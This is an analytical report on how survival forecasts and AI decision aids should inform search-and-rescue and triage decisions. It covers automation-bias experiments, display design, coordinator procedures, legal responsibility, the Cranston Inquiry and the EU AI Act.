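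*ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning system that combines drone video with data from sensors on soldiers' chests. The system is meant to grade injuries as low, mild or severe, and a medic makes the final decision. In the test, it recognised what people were doing with 85.7 percent accuracy. But these people were healthy cadets acting out four kinds of injured behaviour, such as limping or collapsing, and two uninjured ones, crawling and running. Recognising these acted behaviours is much easier than judging how badly someone is hurt.

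The cadets' heart and breathing rates were also too healthy, so Ahmad and colleagues altered them with a program trained on records from more than 90 intensive-care patients. A cadet acting a collapse was given signs like those of a cardiac arrest. Because the alteration depended on which injury the cadet was acting, the altered signals could themselves have revealed the answer. A test on real casualties would avoid this problem but would be hard to arrange ethically.

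Adeel Khalid's group at Kennesaw State University has built a drone for finding people lost in the wilderness. Khalid explains in an article republished by The Laconia Daily Sun that the drone searches in a grid. When it finds someone, it checks whether the person is upright or lying down and measures their forehead temperature. An AI model then assesses whether the person is conscious and looks for temperatures that could indicate heat stress, hypothermia or death.

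In field trials, the drone measured forehead temperatures consistently in volunteers from the research team. Khalid gives no figures for how often it correctly detects consciousness or death, and trials with walking volunteers can't show whether it would mistake a living person for a dead one. That mistake seems most likely in severe hypothermia, because the person may be motionless with a very cold forehead and still recover.

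Even an accurate classifier could be dangerous if a rescue service acted on its labels without checking them. Suppose drones find 100 motionless people, of whom 20 are alive, and the software is right 95 percent of the time for both the living and the dead. It labels 77 people dead, of whom 76 are dead and one is alive. If the service never sends a team to the people labeled dead, it abandons that survivor. Sending a team later would still delay the survivor's rescue, perhaps fatally, but would leave a chance of saving them.

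### Delegating the order but not the end

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that trusting a system with every problem requires near-perfect agreement on values and complete trust in its knowledge. It also argues that delegating a particular task can be the best choice even when the system's values differ considerably from the user's, because greater accuracy can make up for the difference. The actions the system can take also matter, since a program that can only reorder a list of search areas can do less harm than one that can send the helicopter home.

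A program can suitably be left to choose the order of a search, because each result is a check on its choice. If the first team finds nothing in the gully, the next team can go to the forest. The wrong order can still kill the walker. If he is in the forest, his chance of being alive might fall from 90 percent to 60 percent while the team searches the gully. If the program had ended the search instead, he would have lost almost all of his remaining chance.

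A service can formally reverse the suspension of a search, but once the crews have gone home, new evidence arrives only by luck, as when a passing ship found the fisherman from the *Evening*, and the person may die in the meantime. Searching places in the wrong order is just as irreversible when there is time to search only one, so the coordinator should decide the order too.

A service could also let a program extend a search but never end it. This rule is comparable to a result in *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), which analyses how to delegate treatment decisions to an AI that may not share its designer's aims. In its model, the designer can limit how many people the AI treats and what information it receives, and the best restrictions on information are one-sided. A rescue coordinator would still need the power to overrule the program, because the extra hours could endanger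 crews or keep them from helping someone else.

The same limits suit a mass-casualty event in which no medic is free. A program could decide whom the first medics should reach, since there may otherwise be no ranking. It could then update the list as people get better or worse. If it labels someone dead or "expectant", that person should move down the list but stay on it until a medic has checked them.

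## Which decision aids keep human judgement at work?

A decision aid keeps coordinators using their own judgement if it gives them a reason to think before they accept its output. In one experiment, people followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Explanations and confidence figures have a weaker record. The evidence comes from medicine and online tasks, and none of the participants was a search coordinator.

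### What the Coast Guard wanted on the screen

In 2008, the U.S. Coast Guard asked its own staff and outside physiologists what a new survival tool should do. Turner and colleagues used the answers to write 41 requirements and mock up the screen. One requirement was that the tool inform the decision to continue or suspend a search without dominating it or making it harder.

Some of the duty officers' other requests conflict with this. They asked for a single limit for all districts, beyond which nobody would need to search, and for a grey bar on the graph labelled "ACTSUS RECOMMENDED" (ACTSUS is the Coast Guard's abbreviation for suspending an active search). A coordinator who searched past that bar would have much more to explain than one who stopped there. Turner's team kept a line on the graph but left out the recommendation. This was the right choice, because the program has no information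 on the area covered or the state of the crews.

Another line in the mock-up prompted the coordinator to consider notifying the next of kin. Staff at the workshop said that policy called for notification 24 hours before a suspension. The prompt could therefore set the end of a search a day in advance, before the last crews had reported.

Staff also disliked the single figure that CESM gave them, and wanted the best, worst and most likely cases on one graph. Their example was a sinking fishing vessel whose crew might be wearing underwear, working clothes or survival suits, and might be in a raft or in the water. Under the proposed design, the program would simulate 100 people of varied build in each of these six situations and draw one survival curve per situation.

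Several curves are better than one number because they show how much the forecast depends on unconfirmed facts. At the physiologists' workshop, some argued for optimistic assumptions so that no search would end too early, while others pointed out that planners also need to know how quickly to respond. Two curves meet both needs. For the average man in rough water at 7 °C, the Army's model predicts survival for 7.5 hours in a swimsuit and 25.1 hours in the warmest dry suit. If nobody knows which he is wearing, the coordinator should try to get a boat to him within 7.5 hours and should not presume him dead before 25.1 hours have passed.

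But someone could survive longer than the best curve shows. All six curves assume the same fatal core temperature and that the person is afloat, so an error in either assumption would shift them all together. The graph also doesn't give the probability of each outfit, and a coordinator might take the middle curve as the most likely because it is in the middle.

The words that replaced percentages on the graph stood for these ranges:

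| Chance of being alive | Word |
|---|---|
| Above 80% | Good |
| 50–80% | Fair |
| 20–50% | Poor |
| 5–20% | Unlikely |
| Below 5% | Deceased |

On the mock-up, the last two share the label "Unlikely/Deceased", so the scale is least informative when a coordinator is deciding whether to stop. The hill walker in the invented case would have had the same label at noon, when his chance of being alive was 10 percent, and at dusk, when it was 2 percent. If the forecasts are right, four out of every 100 people with a 4 percent chance are alive, but the scale labels all 100 "Unlikely/Deceased".

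The mock-up still included some numbers, in a box showing when the chance of survival would fall below 50 and 10 percent. A better compromise would be to print the percentage range next to each word and replace "Deceased" with "below 5 percent".

Turner and colleagues report that the physiologists, unlike the duty officers, thought showing past survival cases would help coordinators, but the workshop minutes record divided opinion. The officers' worry about relatives is reasonable, because a family that reads about Rob Hewitt's 75 hours in the water might expect a man without a wetsuit to last as long. But the design already included a button for a simplified version to show relatives, and the designers could have left the cases out of only that version. Without the cases, a coordinator can't see that someone survived 46 hours longer than the graph's maximum. A fair display would show what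 each survivor was wearing and include people who died in similar water.

The officers also rejected a curve of the person's core temperature, because too little is known about the temperature at which people die. The predicted survival time depends on that same temperature, so leaving out the curve hides the uncertainty from users without reducing the error in the forecast.

Two less noticeable requirements may help judgement more than the scale or the curves. The screen was to show the inputs next to the forecast, and a recalculate function was to let the user change one input and rerun the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

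### Deciding before seeing the forecast

A coordinator who writes down an estimate before opening the program can compare the forecast with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave correct advice for three quarters of the meals.

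Some participants immediately saw the advice and an explanation, sometimes with a confidence figure. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or press a button before they saw the advice. Those who answered first could then revise their answer. Some participants answered without any AI. The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Decide first, wait or ask |
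|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The slower designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy was almost the same with immediate advice and the slower designs, which suggests that the slower designs also led people to reject some good advice. On meals where the AI was right, accuracy was roughly 72 percent with immediate advice and 67 percent with the slower designs, as calculated from the table. At these rates, if the AI had been wrong only a tenth of the time, overall accuracy would have been 66 percent with immediate advice and 63 percent with the slower designs. Slowing people down therefore helps most when the AI is often wrong, or when its errors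 do more harm than its correct advice does good.

The three slower designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they made an initial decision before seeing a recommendation.

Making an estimate before seeing the program's forecast only partly protects a coordinator's own judgement. Participants in the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues had judged every image without help, but still moved about halfway towards the program's figure. They had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, so a coordinator who has just written "30 hours" may hold to it more firmly.

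Holding too firmly to a first judgement is also a risk. According to research summarised in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice far from what they first thought, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed with them. A coordinator who expected 30 hours and sees a forecast of 10 should check the clothing, the water temperature and the starting time before siding with either number.

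Services may also resist the slower designs. Participants found them more complex than immediate advice, and the more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A service that chose its software by staff preference could end up with the version its staff over-rely on.

The written estimate can also help measure reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures it by comparing people's first decisions with their final ones. If the person and the system agree from the start, this comparison can't show whether the person relied on the system.

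Suppose a coordinator's first choice between two valleys differs from the program's in 30 searches. The program is right in 18 of them, and the coordinator switches to its choice in 15 of those. The program is wrong in the other 12, and the coordinator switches in 8. Under-reliance is then 3 in 18, or 17 percent, and over-reliance is 8 in 12, or 67 percent. If the service recorded only the final choices, it would know that 19 of the 30 were right, but not that the coordinator had given up 8 of their 12 correct first choices.

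### Withholding doubtful predictions

Another remedy, selective prediction, hides predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 259 clinicians from nine U.S. states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. They then decided whether to treat each condition.

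Each clinician handled three patients without AI and then six with it. In one group, the clinicians saw a prediction for every condition. In the other, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the wrong predictions. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every error. To imitate an imperfect filter, they also hid some correct predictions, which made up about 11 percent of those hidden. The table covers decisions on conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or hidden, and the matching decisions without AI.

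| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians missed as many conditions as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although all had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Conditions that the AI mentioned may also have come to mind more easily.

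Tiredness or haste could explain part of the increase in missed conditions, because clinicians always worked through the cases without AI first. The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and only 2 among those who had, which suggests that practice may help. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

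For rescue, the missed conditions are the more worrying error because they resemble leaving a living person without help. Suppose a program shows a survival forecast for a man in a raft but withholds one for a man in the water because the sea conditions are unknown. The coordinator might then think mainly about the man in the raft. The program should therefore explain why a forecast is missing, with a message such as "No forecast: the child is shorter than the model allows. The child's chances may be good or poor." The study did not test a message like this.

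A real program also couldn't hide all of its errors, because it would have to recognise them first.

### Showing uncertainty and giving reasons

Some evidence supports showing people how sure a system is. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a confidence score helped people calibrate their trust in the model. In the meal experiment, however, people who saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. Someone who doubts the AI's advice may still not know a better answer.

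A display for coordinators could name the source of the uncertainty in a survival forecast. If it shows "seventeen hours longer if he is wearing a dry suit", the coordinator can ring the missing man's wife to ask what he was wearing, whereas "plus or minus nine hours" gives the coordinator nothing to act on. This argument is based on how searches work and still needs to be tested.

Explanations can make people less likely to notice an AI's mistakes, even though they are meant to help. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people treat having an explanation as a sign of competence. Their own experiment can't confirm this, because every participant who received advice could also see an explanation, but it suggests that people pay explanations little attention. All of the AI's mistakes came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The explanation listed the ingredients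 the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the picture could have noticed that something was missing. People who were shown the list immediately still followed the wrong advice 64 percent of the time.

A coordinator could just as easily overlook "swimsuit" in a list of inputs. Explanations may work better when users also have a task to do. *First Impressions* also mentions a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved predictions of diabetes. A survival program could similarly display the question "Who told you what he was wearing?" before it shows an estimated survival time.

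Conversation is less clearly an improvement. *Annie, Are You Okay?* reports that talking with a chatbot can help people judge when to rely on the AI better than a fixed explanation does, but can also lead them to rely on it too much when it is wrong. A chatbot that answers every objection could lead a tired coordinator to drop a correct one.

### Training on the system's failures

Coast Guard staff told Turner's team in 2008 that they used CESM as a "black box". The search school gave it half an hour or a single slide, and some courses left it out. Nobody at the workshop had known there was a user manual. Turner and colleagues recommended a reference document and a proper training module, and the physiologists wanted users to learn the model's limitations as well as its functions.

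Bengio and colleagues report that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, so a new coordinator should probably see its failures early on. They also describe a proposal for "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically checks whether its staff follow an AI too readily. They give no results for these drills and warn that how useful such measures are depends heavily on the setting.

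A drill for coordinators could use the accidents on which the Army tested its model. In one exercise, the trainee would get the forecast for the people at Chamberlain Lake, who died long before the model predicted. In another, the instructor would enter the wrong clothing and see whether the trainee noticed. The drill would also need cases that the model predicted well, such as the deaths at Guaymas, because training only on failures would teach coordinators to ignore the forecast, which many of them already distrusted. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, which offers some indirect support for training, but they differed from the civilians in other ways too.

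Coordinators should also plan some practice searches without the software. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' unaided tumour detection fell by about 6 percent after several months of working with AI. A coordinator who has lost the habit of estimating would have little to write down before opening the forecast.

### Discounting a map that may be wrong

A coordinator can also allow for a mistaken model in the arithmetic. Suppose a map divides the ground into ten equal areas and gives one of them a probability of 0.7. The other nine share the remaining 0.3, or about 0.033 each. The coordinator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the map depends on a false assumption, for example that the man set out for the ridge. In that case he could be anywhere, so each area gets 0.1. The probability for the favoured area becomes:

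0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.58

For each of the others it becomes:

0.80 × 0.033 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.047

The combined probability that the man is in one of the nine other areas rises from 0.30 to 0.42. A single team should still go to the favoured area. The discount matters when there are several teams, because each extra team sent to the same area adds less to the chance of finding him. The table gives the probability of a find that each team adds, assuming that each has an independent 0.6 chance of detecting the man if he is in its area.

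| | Map taken at face value | Map discounted |
|---|---|---|
| First team in the favoured area | 0.420 | 0.348 |
| Second team there | 0.168 | 0.139 |
| Third team there | 0.067 | 0.056 |
| Fourth team there | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| A team in any other area | 0.020 | 0.028 |

If the forecast is taken at face value, all four teams belong in the favoured area. A 20 percent doubt about the forecast justifies sending one team elsewhere, where it would do more good, but not spreading the teams evenly. The case for moving a team is stronger if the other three would all fail to find the missing person for the same reason, such as thick undergrowth.

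A failed search also counts against the map itself. If the map's assumptions are true, three teams in the favoured area will fail to find him about 34 percent of the time. If they are false, the teams will fail about 91 percent of the time. After three failures, the chance that the assumptions are false is:

(0.20 × 0.91) ÷ (0.20 × 0.91 + 0.80 × 0.34) = 0.40

The coordinator's doubt has doubled, and the time has come to look again at where the man was going.

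The same method works for survival forecasts, where it can make a bigger difference. Take the walker's 2 percent chance of being alive at dusk, and suppose there is a 20 percent chance that he reached a hut, where his chance would be 40 percent:

0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.096

That is almost five times the program's figure, and enough to change a decision to stop.

The 20 percent is the weak point because it is a guess unless the service has counted how often its assumptions failed in past searches. A coordinator could also choose the number to justify a plan they prefer, so they should write it down before doing the calculation. If there is a specific alternative, it is better to use that than "anywhere", as in the Air France map based on the assumption that both beacons were silent.

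### A procedure for the coordinator

The following five steps combine these remedies and need only a sheet of paper and a second person. The examples are from the invented search for the hill walker.

| Step | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write down your own estimate before opening the forecast | "Forest, alive until about four" | Tested in an online experiment, not in rescue |
| State the assumptions behind the plan | "He reached the ridge, he is uninjured, he has his winter jacket" | Reasoned |
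| Name what would overturn them | "The jacket is still at home, or his phone connected on the far side" | Reasoned |
| Set times for review | When the first team reports, at one in the morning, at first light, before any suspension | Pauses tested in medicine, fixed times in rescue only reasoned |
| Have a second person argue for the alternative | "He is in the forest and can still shout" | Reasoned |

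The medical evidence for pauses is indirect. According to Buçinca and colleagues, studies have found that measures taken at the moment of decision, which can include checklists and diagnostic time-outs, improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias does. Asking someone to rule out an alternative is another measure of this kind, but their experiment did not include it.

Writing assumptions down lets other people check them. In 2021, the Dover coordinator did not record his belief that a rescued boat was the sinking one. If he had written "The second boat is Charlie" and, next to it, "wrong if it doesn't match what the callers told us", the day shift could have found the mistake by comparing the rescued boat's description with the callers'.

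Before the team leaves, it is easier to list the evidence that would overturn the forecast. Afterwards, a coordinator who hears that the walker's jacket is still at home may be tempted to assume the walker owned another one. Review times should include the predicted time of collapse, because from then on the walker may be unable to answer searchers. The coordinator should also review the decision whenever any of the listed evidence arrives.

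These steps should not delay the first team. In the invented case, the coordinator can write one line, send the team out, and complete the other steps while it walks. The full procedure is more useful for placing later teams and deciding whether to suspend the search, when there is usually time for a ten-minute argument.

The second person should hear the facts before hearing the forecast or the coordinator's opinion, or both will start from the same number. At a small control post, the second person could be an officer in another district, reached by telephone. The job should rotate, because colleagues may stop listening to someone who objects every night. When the question is whether to suspend the search, the second person should argue that the missing person is alive, say where they would have to be, and propose the easiest way to check.

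## Who answers for a death when the forecast was wrong?

The developer, the rescue service, the search coordinator and the commander usually share responsibility for a death that follows a wrong survival forecast, because each controls a different part of the decision. The coordinator is the easiest to blame because they are closest to the search. Families get limited help from the law. American courts rarely hold the Coast Guard liable for a poor search, and the European Union's AI rules probably don't cover the physics models that coastguards use.

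A death doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong. Suppose a service suspends 100 searches when each missing person has a 2 percent chance of being alive, and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. About two of the 100 will be alive, and the chance that at least one is alive is:

1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87

The forecasts contain no error, so the person to question about those deaths is whoever decided that 2 percent was low enough to stop.

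### From developer to commander

| | Controls | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Equations, default settings, accepted inputs | Errors in the model, and known limits that the developer kept quiet about |
| Rescue service | Choice of program, written rules, training, staffing | An unsuitable program, or staff who can't question it |
| Search coordinator | Facts entered, areas searched, advice to the commander | Facts left unchecked and evidence ignored |
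| Commander | The final decision, in services where only a commander may suspend a search | Accepting the advice without asking for its basis |

These roles need separating because a coordinator can hardly answer for a wrong setting that someone else chose. For example, a developer sets the core temperature at which a program counts a person as dead, and a rescue service accepts or changes it. The coordinator may see only the resulting survival time in hours.

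The Army model's developers warned against making it the main basis for a search decision, so responsibility shifts from them to any service that uses it that way. The service can't then shift that responsibility to a coordinator by repeating the warning if it has given the coordinator only half an hour of training and no other tool.

Developers may soon face more claims in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A family would still have to prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused the death, which is hard when nobody knows how long the person lived.

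### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her 2019 essay *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She argues that this person is usually the nearest operator, who had little control over the system. One of her cases is the crash of Air France 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand after years of relying on automation for most of their flying. Public attention after the crash centred on the pilots' mistakes. Elish accepts that operators make mistakes, but argues that they get more blame than their control over the system justifies.

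In the invented hill walker's case, the survival forecast at the second dusk is 2 percent, and the coordinator ends the search. But the walker has reached a hut, where he dies the following night. The developer and the service point out that the program only gave advice, so the coordinator gets the blame.

The coordinator is in a moral crumple zone if nobody had mentioned a hut and the program had no setting for shelter, because the coordinator had no practical way to know better. But if the walker's wife had mentioned the hut and the coordinator forgot to send anyone there, much of the blame is fair. An investigator can learn from the word "advice" who made the decision, but not whether that person had the means to make a better one.

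Suppose the coordinator overrides the forecast and continues, but the walker is already dead and an avalanche kills a volunteer. Elish's idea fits this case less well, because the coordinator had a real choice. That choice may also have been right, since the earlier calculation for the walker favoured continuing and the avalanche doesn't change it. A coordinator who never wrote the calculation down will struggle to convince anyone of this afterwards.

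A coordinator who overrides the forecast can still become a moral crumple zone if the service depends on such overrides. A service may know that its coordinators habitually search past the forecast survival time, as some American coordinators did, and benefit from the habit. If it then disowns a coordinator whose extra day of searching led to a death, it leaves one employee to answer for the weakness of its software.

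### How the Cranston Inquiry assigned responsibility

The Dover coordinator in the 2021 Channel disaster could easily have become a moral crumple zone, although his mistake was about which boat had been rescued, not about a forecast. In his closing statement to the Cranston Inquiry (2026), Sir Ross Cranston said he had identified failings by individuals but the underlying causes were systemic. He blamed staff shortages, a lack of supervision, the limits of remote support from other stations, and the belief that callers exaggerated. The National's *Failures, mistakes and staffing cuts that led to deadliest English Channel crossing* (2026) quotes the full report's description of the staffing problem as a "significant, systemic failure on the part of government".

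The Cranston Inquiry could trace the problem upwards because managers had left some evidence of what they knew. By August 2021, HM Coastguard had received a warning that its Dover staff were close to exhaustion. The Department for Transport oversees HM Coastguard's parent agency through a board. A document prepared for that board covered the risk that small boats would overwhelm the coastguard, but the inquiry found no record that the board discussed it.

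Cranston had no power to decide civil or criminal liability, which probably made it easier for him to look beyond individuals. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty. French authorities were still conducting a criminal investigation when he reported, and they refused him access to their evidence.

Two of his 18 recommendations directly concern forecasts and responsibility. In Recommendation 9, he asks HM Coastguard to examine whether its cold-water survival model is the most appropriate one, and to make its policies consistent about which facts staff should collect from people in the water. In Recommendation 12, he calls for an independent outside body to assess the coastguard regularly, and suggests the inspectorate that already covers police and fire services.

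In July 2026, the British government accepted 15 recommendations in an interim response, the Department for Transport's *Cranston Inquiry Report* (2026). It postponed its answers on outside inspection, new legislation for the coastguard and who should own the rescue vessels until it finishes a review of the coastguard's parent agency. Ministers are due to receive the review's findings this year.

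HM Coastguard says that it has considered the matter and already uses the most appropriate survival model, because the model follows the international search manual. This shows that the coastguard complies with the standard, but not that the forecasts are accurate. The same response describes a U.S. Coast Guard-led project on the Probability of Survival Decision Aid, which aims to gather enough data to decide whether the manual's guidance needs updating. HM Coastguard has supplied British immersion data since 2022, so it is helping to test the standard that it cites as proof. It also carried out the examination itself, and its response does not compare forecasts with real cases, which an outside inspector could ask it to do.

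The response on collecting facts gives more specific questions. For one person in the water, staff ask about age, physical condition, clothing, flotation, and when and how the person went in. For a group, they prioritize the number of people, flotation, location, weather, visibility and water temperature. The group list is sensible in a crisis, but it omits clothing and time of entry, which can change a forecast by many hours. Staff should ask about these once a rescue is on its way.

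HM Coastguard has also changed the procedure that failed in 2021. Each caller now gets a unique code, which staff match to a boat when rescuers reach it. Dover has 24 more staff than in 2021, and training since 2024 has covered the tendency to assume that a situation is normal. These changes would probably do more to prevent a repeat of the disaster than a better survival model. But Cranston pointed out that his inquiry cannot check whether the government carries out the recommendations it has accepted.

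### Suits over Coast Guard searches

Families in the United States rarely win cases about failed searches. The law allows the Coast Guard to help people in distress but doesn't require it to, so courts have generally found that it has no duty to start a search. Once a search starts, courts apply the Good Samaritan rule, which covers volunteer rescuers. The Coast Guard is liable if its carelessness increases the danger to the person, or if harm follows because someone relied on its help.

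In *Turner v. United States* (2013), a woman who survived a boating accident in North Carolina in which her husband died argued that the Coast Guard had started searching too late. A federal appeals court rejected her claim because the delay had not left the couple worse off than if the Coast Guard had done nothing.

Families did win a lawsuit over the *Morning Dew*, a sailing boat lost off Charleston in December 1997 with a father and three boys. A ship's crewman heard cries from the water and harbour pilots passed his report to the Coast Guard, but the officer on duty did not launch a search. In *Hurd v. United States*, a federal judge held the government liable, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in 2002.

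A second defence protects government decisions that involve a choice of policy, such as how to divide aircraft between two emergencies. Suspending a search often counts as such a choice, but entering the wrong clothing for a missing person into the forecasting program is less likely to. The defence also doesn't cover breaking a mandatory rule. If a manual required crews to search until the survival forecast fell below 5 percent, a coordinator who stopped at 20 percent would have no policy choice to defend. This gives services a legal reason to keep their rules loose, even where a firm rule would protect missing people from a tired coordinator's mistakes.

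The outcome of neither case depended on a survival model. Under the Good Samaritan rule, a wrong forecast alone would probably not make the Coast Guard liable, since a person it stops looking for is usually no worse off than one it never looked for. The family's case would be stronger if a fishing fleet had gone home because the Coast Guard said it was searching.

### What the EU AI Act requires

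The EU's AI Act sets strict duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or prioritizing dispatches, and triaging emergency patients.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer" in the Act) to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

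These duties work against the moral crumple zone because they fall on organisations. A service that assigned oversight to one exhausted coordinator with two trainees would find it hard to show that it had given enough support. But naming an overseer gives everyone else a person to blame, so the overseer's protection depends on whether regulators check training and staffing.

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers who sell in the EU, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It doesn't govern how the American and British coastguards run their searches.

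#### Is a physics model AI?

These duties apply only if the program counts as an AI system. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

The Army's survival model solves heat-balance equations that its developers wrote, so it is probably not AI under the Act. Neither, probably, are drift simulations or the Glasgow walkers, whose rules people also wrote by hand. The Portsmouth survival curves are a harder case because their numbers came from accident records. Still, people chose the form of the curves, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some simple, long-established statistical methods. A machine-learning model trained on past rescues would count as AI under the Act.

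Whether the Act applies therefore depends on how a program works, not on how its forecast can affect a missing person. Two programs could show a coordinator the same 2 percent chance of survival and lead to the same decision to suspend the search, but the Act would cover only the one that uses machine learning.

#### Is ending a search a kind of dispatch?

Annex III is difficult to apply to a machine-learned survival model because it mentions sending help but not withdrawing it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that emergency services may include search and rescue organisations. Software that forecasts a need for help before anyone has called is high-risk only if its purpose is to decide when or where to send responders. That test clearly covers a program that tells the first team to go to the gully before the forest.

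A developer could argue that software used only to decide when to suspend a rescue is not covered by Annex III of the EU AI Act. The Annex III entry on public benefits covers systems used to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them, so the drafters could have mentioned suspending a rescue too, but they didn't.

But a long search is a series of dispatches. Each morning someone decides whether to send the helicopter again, and a forecast that leads them not to affects when and where help goes. The European Commission similarly reads the benefits entry as covering the refusal of a benefit, though the entry doesn't mention refusal. The broader reading of the rescue entry is more convincing, because the danger to life that justifies regulating the first dispatch is just as great when a program helps to cancel a later one.

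A program can fall under the rules even if a person makes the final decision. The Commission's high-risk examples include a wildfire program that recommends where to send staff and only supports human decisions.

The Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, although the Commission wants these exemptions read narrowly, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. The draft exempts a display that shows a commander where casualties are and their body temperatures, because it presents facts without evaluating them. A survival forecast goes further because it uses such facts to estimate a casualty's chance of being alive. The draft also exempts a program that prepares weather-risk information to help position firefighters in advance, if analysts and a commander confirm the priorities. A developer might claim that a survival forecast is preparatory in the same way.

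Another problem with that claim is that the exemptions don't cover systems that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling to include using personal data to predict someone's health, location or movements. A program that uses a man's weight to predict when he will die, or his age to predict where he has walked, seems to profile him.

These arguments could still fail. The guidelines are a draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains. The developer's stated purpose also matters a great deal. If a developer sells a forecast only for training and a service uses it to direct real searches, the Act can treat the service as the developer and give it the developer's duties.

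#### When the duties begin

The Annex III duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI built into certain regulated products, which could include triage software that counts as a medical device.

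Systems in use before the deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A public rescue service that installs a machine-learned survival model in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

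### The records an inquiry would need

To decide who was responsible, an inquiry has to work out whether the model, its input or the decision was at fault. The table shows a record that would make this possible, with invented entries for the hill walker.

| Record | Example | What an inquiry could check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with their source and time | Winter jacket, from his wife at 19:20 | Whether the coordinator used the best information available |
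| Model version and settings | Version 4.1, death at 28 °C | Whether the same inputs give the same forecast |
| Output as shown | Image of the screen: "2% at dusk" | What the coordinator actually saw |
| Alternatives considered | In the hut, 40% | Whether anyone thought of shelter |
| Decision and reason, with name and time | "Hut empty at 14:00. Team needed for injured skier. Suspended 16:40." | Whether the reason fits what people knew then |

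The forecasting program's version and settings are easy to overlook. Lowering the body temperature set as fatal can by itself lengthen a forecast considerably. An investigator who reran the case on an updated program might therefore blame the coordinator for ignoring hours of predicted survival that the original forecast did not include.

The program should save the first three items automatically, because busy staff won't. In 2021, Dover's staff were often too overwhelmed to log information about small boats in their incident software. They answered one call from the sinking boat on a mobile phone that night, but nobody recorded it, and the Cranston Inquiry could not find out what the caller had said. The coordinator has to write down the alternatives and the reason, which takes two or three lines. A reason such as "Forecast below 5 percent" isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether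 anyone considered that the forecast might be wrong.

Services also need to keep these records for years. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but Cranston reported more than four years after the disaster. In *Turner v. United States*, the court declined to penalise the Coast Guard for no longer having recordings of relevant phone calls, because the Coast Guard had no reason to expect a lawsuit. A service can't predict which suspended search will lead to a lawsuit, so it should keep the full record of every search in which the person was found dead or never found.
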